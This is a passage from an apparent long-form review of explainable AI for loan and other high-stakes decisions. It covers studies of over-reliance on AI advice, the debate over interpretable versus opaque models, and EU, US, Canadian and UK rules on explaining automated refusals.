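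Experts may also express more scepticism about an AI's advice than they act on. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* cites research in which experts rated an AI's advice as lower in quality than non-experts did, but made about as many errors when the advice was wrong. So in the loan experiment, where experts' trust fitted the quality of the system, their decisions might not have matched their ratings.

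### What holds on average

Evidence pooled across many studies is clearest on trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined data from 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust, so explanations are one of several influences on trust. The correlation does not show whether the systems deserved that trust.

The average result is less favourable for decisions. Johnson cites a meta-analysis in which people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. That analysis covers human-AI teams in general, so it does not isolate the effect of explanations. But it does mean that giving an expert an AI's advice and a chance to disagree does not guarantee a better result than letting the stronger of the two decide.

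### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Supporters can reply that many of these experiments tested bad explanations. A heatmap, for example, leaves a doctor to work out what the highlighted area means. *In Search of Verifiability* argues that an explanation helps people make decisions if it lets them verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations don't. Naqvi and colleagues cite research showing that well-designed explanations reduce overreliance by making the AI easier to check.

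Another reason for a refusal letter to state the figures the bank relied on is that an applicant can compare a recorded income with a payslip but has no way to check a SHAP value. Likewise, the loan officer could quickly confirm a missed payment from the file, but would have no quick way to check whether missed payments deserve the weight the model gives them.

An explanation of a loan decision can make the inputs easy to verify but not the prediction, because nobody can check today whether an applicant will repay in three years. Many high-stakes uses of AI have this problem, including predictions of reoffending.

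Other remedies change how people use the AI. Johnson mentions promising results from making people think before they accept an answer, and from letting them explore their own hypotheses. In the apartment experiments, people also caught more mistakes when they made their own estimate first. A plain warning may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested warnings on people who used a biased AI to classify tissue samples for an invented disease, and found that the warnings reduced how much of the bias they took on. A warning is easy to add to a loan officer's screen, although the officer may stop noticing it after a few weeks.

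### Does a matched explanation beat one version for all?

To show that matching works, an experiment would have to give different kinds of reader different versions and compare the result with the best single version. In symbols, matching pays if

$$\sum_r w_r\, q(r, v_r) > \max_v \sum_r w_r\, q(r, v)$$

Here $q(r, v)$ is the share of readers of type $r$ who decide correctly with version $v$, $v_r$ is the version written for them, and $w_r$ is their share of all readers. Suppose that equal numbers of applicants and loan officers look for a wrong income figure, with these invented results:

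| | Plain letter | Technical version |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who spot the error | 60% | 30% |
| Officers who spot the error | 70% | 76% |

If everyone gets the version meant for them, 68% spot the error, compared with 50% if everyone gets the other group's version. An experiment comparing these two arrangements would show a gain of 18 points. But if everyone got the plain letter, which is the best single version, 65% would spot the error. Matching therefore adds only 3 points, and the bank has to maintain two versions.

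None of the experiments described here makes this comparison using people's decisions. The lay readers, clinicians and data scientists who rated XstrAI's texts saw no alternatives. The most direct support for matching is a study cited by Naqvi and colleagues, in which fitting the detail to people's expertise improved outcomes. The chatbot that Xuan and colleagues tested also helped people, but it matched explanations to questions regardless of who was asking, and the benefit may have come from its warnings about an explanation's limits.

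Other results are evidence against grouping readers by job or training. AI students were more impressed by meaningless numbers than lay people were, and radiologists did badly with a format borrowed from their own practice. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), trust in a system that searches for good settings rose whether the explanation used rules, a picture or ordinary language. The experiment didn't match formats to readers, and its finding about trust may not extend to decisions. Still, it gives little reason to expect a large gain from choosing the right format.

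Asking readers how expert they are may not work either. Naqvi and colleagues tried a self-rating scale in their first round of recruitment and dropped it because almost everyone rated themselves highly. Many of them knew much less than they had claimed and were using generative AI during the study. Honest loan applicants would have less reason to exaggerate than these recruits did.

The evidence supports testing each version on the people who will read it. The students in Abba Omar and colleagues' study thought they had written for patients, but a trial with a few patients would probably have shown them that they hadn't. The bank would be safer starting with one plain letter tested on applicants than with four untested versions.

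### Does more depth help when more is at stake?

People might read an explanation more carefully when the stakes are higher, which would make a deeper explanation more useful. Johnson tested part of this idea by raising the stakes without giving any explanations. Participants diagnosed an invented bone disease in block-shaped virtual creatures. An AI gave them advice, which was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. One group heard that the disease was mild and that they could earn a £1.50 bonus. The other heard that it was life-threatening and that they could earn £4.50, but would start to lose the bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%.

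The high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis with AI support but was no more accurate, and it relied more on wrong advice. In the low-stakes group, people who spent longer on a case were more likely to stick to their own correct judgement when the AI was wrong. Raising the stakes removed this advantage. Johnson suggests that people who are unsure of themselves and under pressure may leave the responsibility to the AI.

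The study had only 52 participants, none recruited as medical experts, and the few pounds at stake mattered far less than a patient's life would. Both groups also gave the task a median importance of 5 out of 5, so the two conditions may have felt less different than the researcher intended. A good explanation might still have given the worried group the confidence to disagree. Testing this would require varying both the stakes and the depth of the explanation in the same experiment, which none of the studies here did.

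Johnson's participants took more care but also accepted more of the AI's mistakes. A bank that gives its officers longer explanations for larger loans is relying on the untested assumption that officers will take more care and that this care will make them better at spotting the model's mistakes.

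## When the stakes are highest, is a post-hoc explanation enough?

If higher stakes don't make people better at catching a model's mistakes, a bank can't make an opaque model safe by attaching a longer explanation. Some researchers would replace the model with one that people can understand. Others care less about explanations than about whether the model works and treats people fairly. A more modest view is that post-hoc methods help specialists test models but shouldn't be anyone's reason for trusting a particular decision.

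### The case for a readable model

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for inherently interpretable models in roughly these steps:

1. An explanation that imitates a complex model must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model everywhere, the bank could use the explanation and throw the model away.
2. Readers can't tell where it is wrong. If it is right for 90% of applicants, one in ten gets a false explanation, and none of them knows whether they are the one.
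3. Even a correct explanation may omit what the reader needs. Heatmaps of a dog photograph looked almost the same whether they showed the evidence for "Siberian husky" or for "transverse flute".
4. A readable model is its own explanation, and is often just as accurate.

Rudin concludes that nobody should accept an opaque model for a high-stakes decision without a serious attempt to build a readable one.

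The opening step doesn't apply to counterfactuals, because they don't imitate the model and can be exactly true. Rudin objects that they aren't enough, partly because the smallest useful change may differ from person to person. Model B supports this objection, because its counterfactuals can be true but misleading.

### Three rules against 130 factors

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

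A program called CORELS produced this alternative from data on Broward County, Florida:

| Condition, checked in order | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 20 and male | Arrest within two years |
| Aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences | Arrest within two years |
| More than three earlier offences | Arrest within two years |
| Anyone else | No arrest |

CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

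$$\frac{\text{cases the list gets wrong}}{\text{all cases}} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.01, the program adds a rule only if doing so corrects at least 1% of the cases. It found the best possible list for the Florida data in under a minute. On those data, the list and COMPAS made both kinds of error at similar rates.

A defendant's lawyer can read the list and object that it counts being young and male against someone. A judge can see that it leaves out how serious the current charge is. COMPAS leaves this out too, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

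The example is limited evidence about accuracy. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks people could understand it if the company published it. So the comparison shows that secrecy and 130 factors did not improve accuracy, but it doesn't show that three rules can match the best machine learning. Equal accuracy also doesn't show that either model is good, since both could be mediocre.

### Why a good simple model may exist

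Rudin's more general argument concerns the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same killing. It contains every model that performs almost as well as the best one:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the collection of models under consideration, $L$ measures a model's error, $f^*$ is the best model, and $\varepsilon$ is the extra error allowed. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which a simpler model must exist.

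*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains why such sets might often be large. Suppose two borrowers have identical files, but one later loses their job and defaults. No model could have told them apart. A very flexible model will fit such accidents in the old records and then do worse on new applicants. Analysts therefore choose from a simpler class of models, a larger share of which perform about equally well.

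A bank can check whether it is likely to be in this position. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests training several very different kinds of model on the same data. If they all perform similarly, the Rashomon set is probably large.

The argument is weakest where there is little noise. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) makes an exception for outcomes that a complicated function determines exactly. Identifying a bird's species from a clear photograph comes close to this, because the picture nearly determines the species but the function from pixels to species is complicated. A mathematically simple model may also be hard to read. In the version of the argument in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), the simpler models may be lower-degree polynomials, and a loan officer still couldn't make sense of a low-degree polynomial in 300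 features.

### What readability costs on tables of data

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. According to Rudin, the readable models did just as well as the black boxes, and one of them won a prize. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, also found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability on tabular data.

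Other researchers still describe a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) says that lenders give up readability when they move from logistic regression, a weighted sum of the features, to more accurate combinations of decision trees. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were slightly more accurate.

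Much of the disagreement comes down to which readable model people have in mind, and how strongly the features interact. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compared several on six datasets, including these two:

| Model | Diabetes: ranking accuracy (higher is better) | Bike rentals: typical error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.825 | 142 |
| Separate curve for each feature | 0.829 | 100 |
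| Curves plus pairs of features | 0.831 | 49 |
| Koike's simplified pairs | 0.824 | 66 |

The choice of model hardly matters for the diabetes data, but on bike rentals a model that treats each feature separately does badly because the features interact, as income and savings do in Model A. Adding pairs of features halves the error, but Koike finds the resulting charts too irregular for a practitioner to check against what they know. His own model restricts each pair to a single smooth hill or dip, which makes it easier to read but less accurate on the bike data. A trade-off therefore remains even among models that count as interpretable.

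*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested 16 methods on 216 real datasets. All 16 were interpretable, so the study can't show how much accuracy a bank would lose by choosing a readable model over an opaque one. It does show how much choice a bank has among interpretable methods. On yes-or-no predictions, one additive method had a slight lead and most of the others had overlapping results. A program that searches for small decision trees produced much smaller trees than the usual method and was only slightly less accurate. The methods that aim for simplicity took longer to train, so the bank would need more computing time to use them.

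Requiring a simple model may reduce accuracy. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, cite the argument that the best model in a restricted set can't beat the best of all models, though it could do equally well. Their invented example of law school admissions also shows that fewer total errors isn't better for everyone. A simple model makes nine mistakes on 150 applicants and a neural network makes six, but the simple model wrongly rejects one good applicant and the network wrongly rejects two.

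### Images and text

According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), deep neural networks generally perform best where data are plentiful, although combinations of decision trees usually outperform them on tabular data. Readability is harder to define for images, because people can't interpret a short list of pixels.

Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures. It might identify a sparrow because the head resembles one stored example and the throat another. The network uses these comparisons to reach its answer, so the explanation isn't added afterwards. Rudin reports about the same accuracy as the ordinary networks it was based on. But the network also learns what counts as similar, so a reader can see which two heads it matched without knowing whether the colour, the shape or the lighting made them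 match.

The case for replacing a model with a simpler one is much weaker for text. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) support linear models and decision trees for critical decisions, but think simple substitutes for models of images and text may not exist.

### "Insincere by design"

Babic and Cohen would make readable models the default. They call post-hoc explanations insincere by design, meaning that the method produces a reason that fits the decision without establishing that the decision was made for that reason. They don't suggest that the software intends to deceive anyone.

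In one analogy, a prisoner asks a judge's clerk why the judge refused parole. The clerk looks through the morning's cases, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high school diploma in prison, and gives the prisoner that as the reason. The clerk could equally have noticed that they all wore blue T-shirts. A prisoner who then spends a year studying for a diploma may be no closer to parole.

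The analogy understates what LIME does, because the clerk only looks at past decisions, whereas LIME changes the application and runs the model again. A clerk who could ask the judge to decide the same case with a different T-shirt would soon see that the T-shirt made no difference. The clerk is more like the journalists at ProPublica, who claimed that COMPAS was racially biased. They fitted their own formula to its scores, and the formula used race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not use race at all, because age and criminal record are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern.

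Babic and Cohen also consider it insincere that two applicants can get contradictory explanations. Both explanations could still be true, since a complex model may respond more to grades for one applicant and more to test scores for another. The school becomes insincere when it presents a description of one small region of the model's behavior as its admissions rule.

### Justification instead of explanation

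Babic, Cohen and Savulescu argue that people can trust a model without knowing its reasons, if it is reliable and its decisions are justifiable. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. An appeal court mostly examines whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what motivated the judge.

They use two examples to show that trust and understanding are different. Doctors have trusted paracetamol for decades without fully knowing how it works, because of clinical trials and the institutions behind them. In the second, hypothetical example, a perfectly transparent system for allocating donated organs lowers a patient's chances because the patient drives a red sports car. Understanding that system would make people trust it less.

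Instead of an explanation, they would require a moral case for how the system distributes benefits and harms. They doubt that software should make this case, so people would have to. For a kidney queue, it would cover each patient's need, the transplant's chance of success and how long the patient is likely to live. It might also include absolute rules, such as never considering race. They would examine the results as well as the procedure. If 50 older white patients in poor health all ranked ahead of 50 younger Black patients in good health, the hospital would struggle to justify the queue.

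They leave open exactly when an organisation owes someone a justification. They lean towards requiring one for decisions about scarce resources such as medical care, and towards letting people apply for one in less sensitive cases, much as they would apply for an appeal. Nobody needs a justification for each trade that a trading algorithm makes.

In 2023, two of these three authors, Babic and Cohen, rejected a similar proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who had suggested that a bank could give a refused applicant any legitimate reason consistent with the data. They replied that someone planning their next application needs the actual reason. They were right, and the newer paper doesn't remove the difficulty, because a justification can tell an applicant that the refusal was fair but not what to do about it.

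Justifiability also depends on technical evidence. If race must never affect the kidney queue, someone has to find out whether it does by reading or testing the model, because no moral argument can establish that.

### What testing can miss

Testing can expose some faults better than explanation can. In the trial with hospital clinicians, heatmaps did little to protect them from a model that predicted pneumonia for everyone aged 80 or over. A table of the model's errors by age would have made the problem obvious.

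But test data can have the same faults as the training data. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. Such a network can score well at the hospital that supplied the data and fail at another. Rudin opposes explaining black boxes but concedes that even an explained black box would have revealed this problem.

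A bank's tests also leave out the applicants it refused, a gap noted in its model card. A drug trial can compare patients who did and didn't get the drug, but a bank could do something similar only by lending to some people its model would refuse.

### Post-hoc methods as tools for auditors

Dupont and colleagues at the ACPR see a narrower role for post-hoc methods. They found that financial firms already used these methods widely in internal validation, and they recommend that outside auditors have them too. An auditor can then investigate an odd result, such as a heatmap centred on the word "portable", without having to treat it as the reason for a decision.

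They would combine these methods with two independent tests. In one, the auditor runs the model on a benchmark dataset of real cases, artificial cases or both. The dataset could include pairs of loan applicants who are identical except for their savings. Model B would fail this test because it would approve a high earner with low savings and refuse one with high savings.

In the other test, the auditor builds a separate challenger model and runs it on the same cases. If Model A were the challenger to Model B, the two would disagree about three of the four types of applicant, even though SHAP gives the same explanation for the fourth under both. The auditor can use disagreements to decide which cases to investigate, but not to determine which model is wrong.

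Challenger models take a lot of work to build. Dupont and colleagues say that a bank's credit model typically takes tens of employees several years to develop, and that supervisors didn't normally build a challenger as part of an audit. Each bank also stores its data differently, so a supervisor can't simply reuse one challenger at every bank.

A bank could reduce the extra work by making its challenger a readable model. This would also satisfy Rudin's proposal that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. If the challenger did equally well, the bank would have little reason to keep the opaque model.

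### Choosing between them

Readable models are best suited to decisions about loans, bail and parole, because the data come in tables, the outcomes are noisy, and the people affected may need to plan or appeal. Babic and Cohen would consider requiring such models for organ allocation and criminal justice, even if that meant losing some accuracy. That is reasonable where the public has to accept the rule as well as its results.

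Tested performance deserves more weight in reading medical scans, where a readable model may perform worse and doctors can often confirm the diagnosis later. The tests should come from several hospitals and cover each group of patients. Post-hoc analysis with independent tests suits opaque systems already in use or that nobody has managed to replace. It can also support the testing of medical models, as the X-ray case shows.

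The size of the accuracy gap between the readable model and the opaque one would decide many disputed cases, if both were tested on the same data after a real effort to build the readable one. On 20,000 loans, a gap of one percentage point means 200 more wrong decisions. The bank can weigh these against the errors that staff and applicants catch because they can read the model. It also matters whether anyone ever learns the true outcomes, including for people the system turned down, and whether those people need to know what to change.

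If the readable model is much worse and nobody can check the opaque model's results, a post-hoc explanation is not a substitute for checking them. The bank would then have no good grounds for letting either model decide.

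## What does the law require to be explained, and to whom?

The law dictates some of these choices. In the European Union, two laws apply when a bank uses a model in refusing a loan. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people rights over the use of their personal data. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems. The United States, Canada and the United Kingdom have no equivalent of the AI Act, and they differ considerably in what a refused applicant can find out.

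### Three documents for three readers

Most of the AI Act's duties to explain apply only to high-risk systems. Some of these are products, or parts of products, that EU safety law covers, such as medical devices. Others are stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, education and assessing a person's creditworthiness. Annex III therefore covers the loan model, but not a model that only detects financial fraud.

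The Act requires a different account of a high-risk system for each kind of reader:

| Article | Reader | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | National authorities and the bodies that certify systems | Technical documentation |
| 13 | The deployer | Instructions for use |
| 86 | The affected person | An explanation of the decision |

The technical documentation is the most detailed of these. *Article 11*, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider to write it before the system goes on the market, keep it up to date, and include enough information for an authority to judge whether the system complies with the Act. The required contents, listed in the Commission's *Annex IV*, begin with the system's purpose, its version and the other software it works with. Smaller companies may fill in a simplified form instead.

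The instructions for use resemble a legally required model card. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that might reduce that accuracy, and the measures that let people oversee the system. However, two items that a loan officer would particularly want are conditional. The provider must give performance figures for particular groups only "when appropriate", and must describe the system's ability to explain its own outputs only "where applicable". A provider could use the first condition to leave out the breakdown by group that model cards were invented to supply. If the bank developed the model itself, it is both provider and deployer, so its staff write the instructions for their own colleagues.

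The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out the applicant's right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 excludes systems that help run critical infrastructure, even though they are on the Annex III list.

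The Act thus matches explanations to both reader and risk, as the French supervisor's four levels do, but its duties mostly either apply or don't, rather than increasing with the risk. A small personal loan and a large mortgage carry the same duties because both involve a credit assessment.

### When do these rules start?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses covered by the December 2027 date.

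The postponement covers the parts of the Act that classify systems as high-risk and set out the duties of providers and deployers, including Articles 11 and 13. Article 86 is a harder case because it is in a later chapter, whose starting date did not change. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu, which publishes the Act, therefore lists December 2027 for stand-alone systems in *Article 13* and 2 August 2026 in *Article 86*.

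An applicant who relied on the August date might still not get an explanation. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk is among those postponed. A bank could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk yet. The applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit assessment, and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to delay the right to an explanation.

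The bank's better argument is a transitional rule in Article 111. Under the amended article, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new dates only if the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline in August 2030. Read literally, the transitional rule also covers Article 86, so a bank that launched its loan model in 2025 and never redesigned it might owe applicants no explanation under the Act even in 2029. Much would depend on whether retraining a model on newer loans counts as a change of design. Until a court decides these points, the applicant is safer relying on other laws.

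To ask for an explanation, applicants also need to know that the bank is using a high-risk system. The deployer's duty to tell them has been postponed, so the bank doesn't have to do so yet, even if the right to an explanation under Article 86 already applies.

Enforcement may start slowly too. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that by summer 2026 only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had formally notified the Commission of their main contact point for the Act, and three more countries had done so provisionally.

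### A form that marks who may read each item

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models that other companies build into their own products. These rules have applied since August 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission published a code of practice for developers of these models on 10 July 2025. The code is voluntary and includes a Model Documentation Form that developers can use to meet their legal duties.

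The form shows which of three recipients each item is for: the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator), national authorities, or the "downstream providers" who build systems on the model. Downstream providers learn what the model is for, what kinds of input it accepts and what they need to connect it to their software. Information about the computing power and energy used in training is for the authorities. Companies should give downstream providers their information without waiting for a request, but the authorities receive theirs only when the AI Office asks for it, either for itself or for a national authority.

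This matches information to readers more precisely than assigning each reader a level, because one document serves everyone and each item can be withheld for its own reason. A bank could mark up its own model file in the same way, but it would need to add a column for the people a finished system makes decisions about, since the form has none.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading European case on explaining a decision arose under the GDPR, not the AI Act. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of her credit standing. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-checking company. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer law blog, adds that CK's credit score was good.

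The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK this information, or at least had not adequately explained why it couldn't. When CK tried to have the ruling enforced, the Vienna court responsible for enforcing it was unsure what the company had to provide. In February 2022, it referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which answered on 27 February 2025 in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*.

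According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment, a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person assessed can understand which of their personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that would be neither a concise nor an intelligible explanation.

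The Court set out a full duty to explain, even though the sum at stake was very small. It left the dispute to the Vienna court, but its reading of the GDPR binds other national courts that face a similar question.

### What would satisfy the Court?

The words "actually applied" amount to a legal demand for faithfulness. A letter that gave plausible but wrong reasons would not meet it, and neither would a general description of how credit scoring works. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, notes that the judgment refers to the result of the "actual" profiling.

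A list of SHAP values probably isn't enough either. It shows which data the bank used but, as with Model A, gives a poor idea of how the bank used them. A counterfactual would show this, and it is the kind of information the Court meant when it mentioned different data leading to a different result. However, the Court didn't require counterfactuals, and a single one can mislead, as Model B showed. The safest letter would state the recorded figures, explain in words how the model used them, and give one or two changes that would have altered the result, noting the limits of these examples.

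The applicant would still have to take most of such a letter on trust, so the Court's approach to trade secrets matters more than it may seem.

### Who sees the trade secret?

Dun & Bradstreet's scoring method is commercially valuable, and competitors might learn from a detailed explanation of it. Austrian law denied people access, as a rule, to information that would reveal a company's trade secrets. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

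A company that wants to keep information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if the explanation would expose other people's personal data, for instance by comparing CK with named customers.

This gives the technical detail to a reader who can compel the company to produce it and may be able to understand it. The applicant still gets a short explanation, and someone independent can check whether it is true. But the check happens only in a dispute over secrecy, and only if the authority has staff who can test a model. A company that sends a fluent but unfaithful letter may never be checked if it claims no secrets.

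### Which European right applies?

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC reads this to mean that if the GDPR's right to an explanation applies, Article 86 does not. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, published an opinion piece arguing that the new right therefore "lingers in the shadow" of the older one and may have limited practical effect.

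The two rights differ mainly in how much human involvement they allow. The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so if the bank's loan officer really reviews each case, the bank can argue that the right doesn't apply. Article 86 covers any decision based on the system's output. The CJEU narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. So a loan officer who approves almost every recommendation doesn't take the case outside the GDPR.

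For ordinary personal loans, a third law may matter more than either. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in 2023, covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 other than mortgages. If a lender's credit assessment uses automated processing of personal data, even partly, the borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view, and have a person review the decision. National laws carrying out the directive were due to apply from 20 November 2026. Someone refused a car loan by an officer who used a model can rely on this directive without waiting to see what happens to Article 86. Article 86 would add more for mortgages and for decisions outside lending, such as hiring.

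### America: reasons for every refusal

In American credit law, the duty to explain a refusal is the same whether a person or a model made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its main regulation, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. The lender can't just cite its internal policy or say that the applicant's score was too low.

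A lender's duty to explain doesn't vary with the stakes, so an applicant for a store card gets the same kind of notice as one for a mortgage. In 2022 the CFPB told lenders that they could not use a model's complexity as an excuse for failing to explain its decisions. The duty comes from a statute, so it does not depend on that guidance or on how active the agency is.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps applicants correct mistakes in their credit reports. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must name the agency that supplied the report and disclose any credit score it used, along with the main factors behind the score. The applicant then has 60 days to request a free copy of the report and can dispute errors in it.

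The American notice is quicker and more widely available than the European explanation, but it is less detailed, because lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone.

Applicants may also find it harder to act on the reasons they are given. In late 2025 the CFPB moved to drop the "effects test" from its credit regulation. Under that test, a neutral-looking rule can count as discrimination if it harms one group more than others without good reason. Without it, applicants would still get the same reasons in the notice, but someone who suspects that a stated reason works against people of their ethnicity would have a weaker case.

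### Canada: explanations inside the bank

The Canadian rules most relevant to this subject are for the bank's own staff. Guideline E-23 sets out how federally regulated banks and insurers should manage the risk of relying on models, including AI models. Their supervisor, OSFI, published the final version in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027.

A bank has to keep an inventory of its models and rate the risk of each. Models with higher ratings need more thorough documentation, independent review and monitoring. This scale is finer than the AI Act's because the bank rates each model individually instead of checking whether its use is on a list. It shares the French scheme's weakness, because the bank does the rating and may pay more attention to its own losses than to the applicant's.

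The guideline gives the validation team and OSFI's examiners plenty of documentation to read, but it gives the refused applicant no right to an explanation. Under federal privacy law, the applicant can see the personal information the bank holds about them and have errors corrected. Quebec's private-sector privacy law goes further. Since September 2023, a business it covers has had to tell people when it makes a decision about them by purely automated means. If they ask, the business must also tell them which personal information it used and the reasons and principal factors behind the decision. It must give them a chance to put their case to an employee who can review the decision. A customer of a provincially regulated credit union could clearly use this right, but a federally regulated bank might dispute that it applies.

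### Britain: data protection and a call for more

The UK has no general AI law. It kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since amended it, most recently through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. That Act gives organisations more freedom to make significant decisions without human involvement, but they must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, contest the result and have a person intervene. People can still request meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision. British courts may consider the Dun & Bradstreet judgment but don't have to follow it.

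These safeguards apply only when no human is meaningfully involved in the decision. A bank whose loan officers make the final decision can therefore avoid them, and Britain has no equivalent of Article 86 to cover that case. The ICO's guidance on explaining AI decisions covers more cases, but it is voluntary. A lender that refuses a loan because of information from a credit reference agency must at least name the agency.

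Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights thinks this is inadequate. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), draws on ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions, and calls the legal landscape "patchy and confused". The committee found that people often don't know that AI is affecting them, and that it isn't clear why the systems produce the results they do. Many regulators deal with some of the harms, but none coordinates the others, so some people who are harmed can't get redress.

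The committee also objects that large developers can pass legal liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot problems. A small lender that buys a scoring model, for example, has to answer an applicant's questions when only the provider may know the answers. Article 13 of the AI Act addresses the same problem by making the provider supply instructions, and the dedicated AI Bill that the committee proposes could do something similar. The committee wants the government to set up a new regulator, ban the most dangerous uses and regulate the others according to risk, but ministers are free to reject its recommendations.

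### Can technical explanations deliver what these rights promise?

Critics doubt that existing explanation methods can meet these laws' requirements. BEUC quotes the American legal scholar Margot Kaminski's principle that what people need to be told depends on what other rights they have. For example, someone with a right to correct their data needs to see the errors in it, and someone with a right not to suffer discrimination needs to see which factors a decision used.

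Feature attributions do poorly by this standard. They don't reveal a wrong income figure unless the letter also states the figure. One applicant's attributions can't show whether the model treats women worse than men, because that requires results for many applicants. Freiesleben and colleagues argued that strange behaviour in a model doesn't prove that a particular refusal was wrong.

Górski raises a more fundamental objection, that an explanation can show that age counted against an applicant but not whether the lender was entitled to count it. The law on this varies by country. EU equality law bans race and sex discrimination in services such as lending but leaves age to national law. An American lender may use age in a statistically sound scoring system, as long as it doesn't count being 62 or over against the applicant. The applicant could not learn any of this from an analysis of the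 model, and neither the GDPR nor Article 86 clearly requires the bank to justify its choice of factors in the letter.

BEUC worries that Article 86 could become a formality, with companies sending bland, unhelpful paragraphs. It wants official guidelines requiring an explanation to contain enough information for the person to recognise a possible breach of the law, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight. Companies would provide explanations without being asked, and would have to give reasons promptly if they refused to give one.

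A letter explaining a single decision can hardly show that the provider used biased data or skipped its tests. That evidence is in the technical documentation, which the applicant has no right to see. BEUC's two-step procedure is more realistic. The applicant would first get an explanation and then, if something looked wrong, complain to the authority that supervises the Act, which can read the documentation. The European Union's 2026 amendments support this route, because bodies that enforce equality law can now obtain the documentation through that authority when they need it for their work.

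In a technical reply, Günther and colleagues suggest that their Explanation Cards, which state how far an explanation can be relied on, could be a practical way to meet some of the AI Act's requirements. The cards would make the provider responsible for preventing misunderstandings, whereas now the reader has to know what not to conclude. That fits the law well, since it is hard to call an explanation "meaningful" if most people draw false conclusions from it. But a card describes what the model does, so it does not address Górski's objection.

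The criticism applies most to a bank that sends out SHAP results and considers its duty done. The CJEU's judgment doesn't require SHAP results, or even mention attribution methods. A bank could meet most of the Court's requirements by providing the recorded data, a plain account of how the model used them, and tested statements about what would have changed the result. The justification Górski wants would have to come from a person at the bank, or from a court applying discrimination law.

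### What the refused applicant could demand

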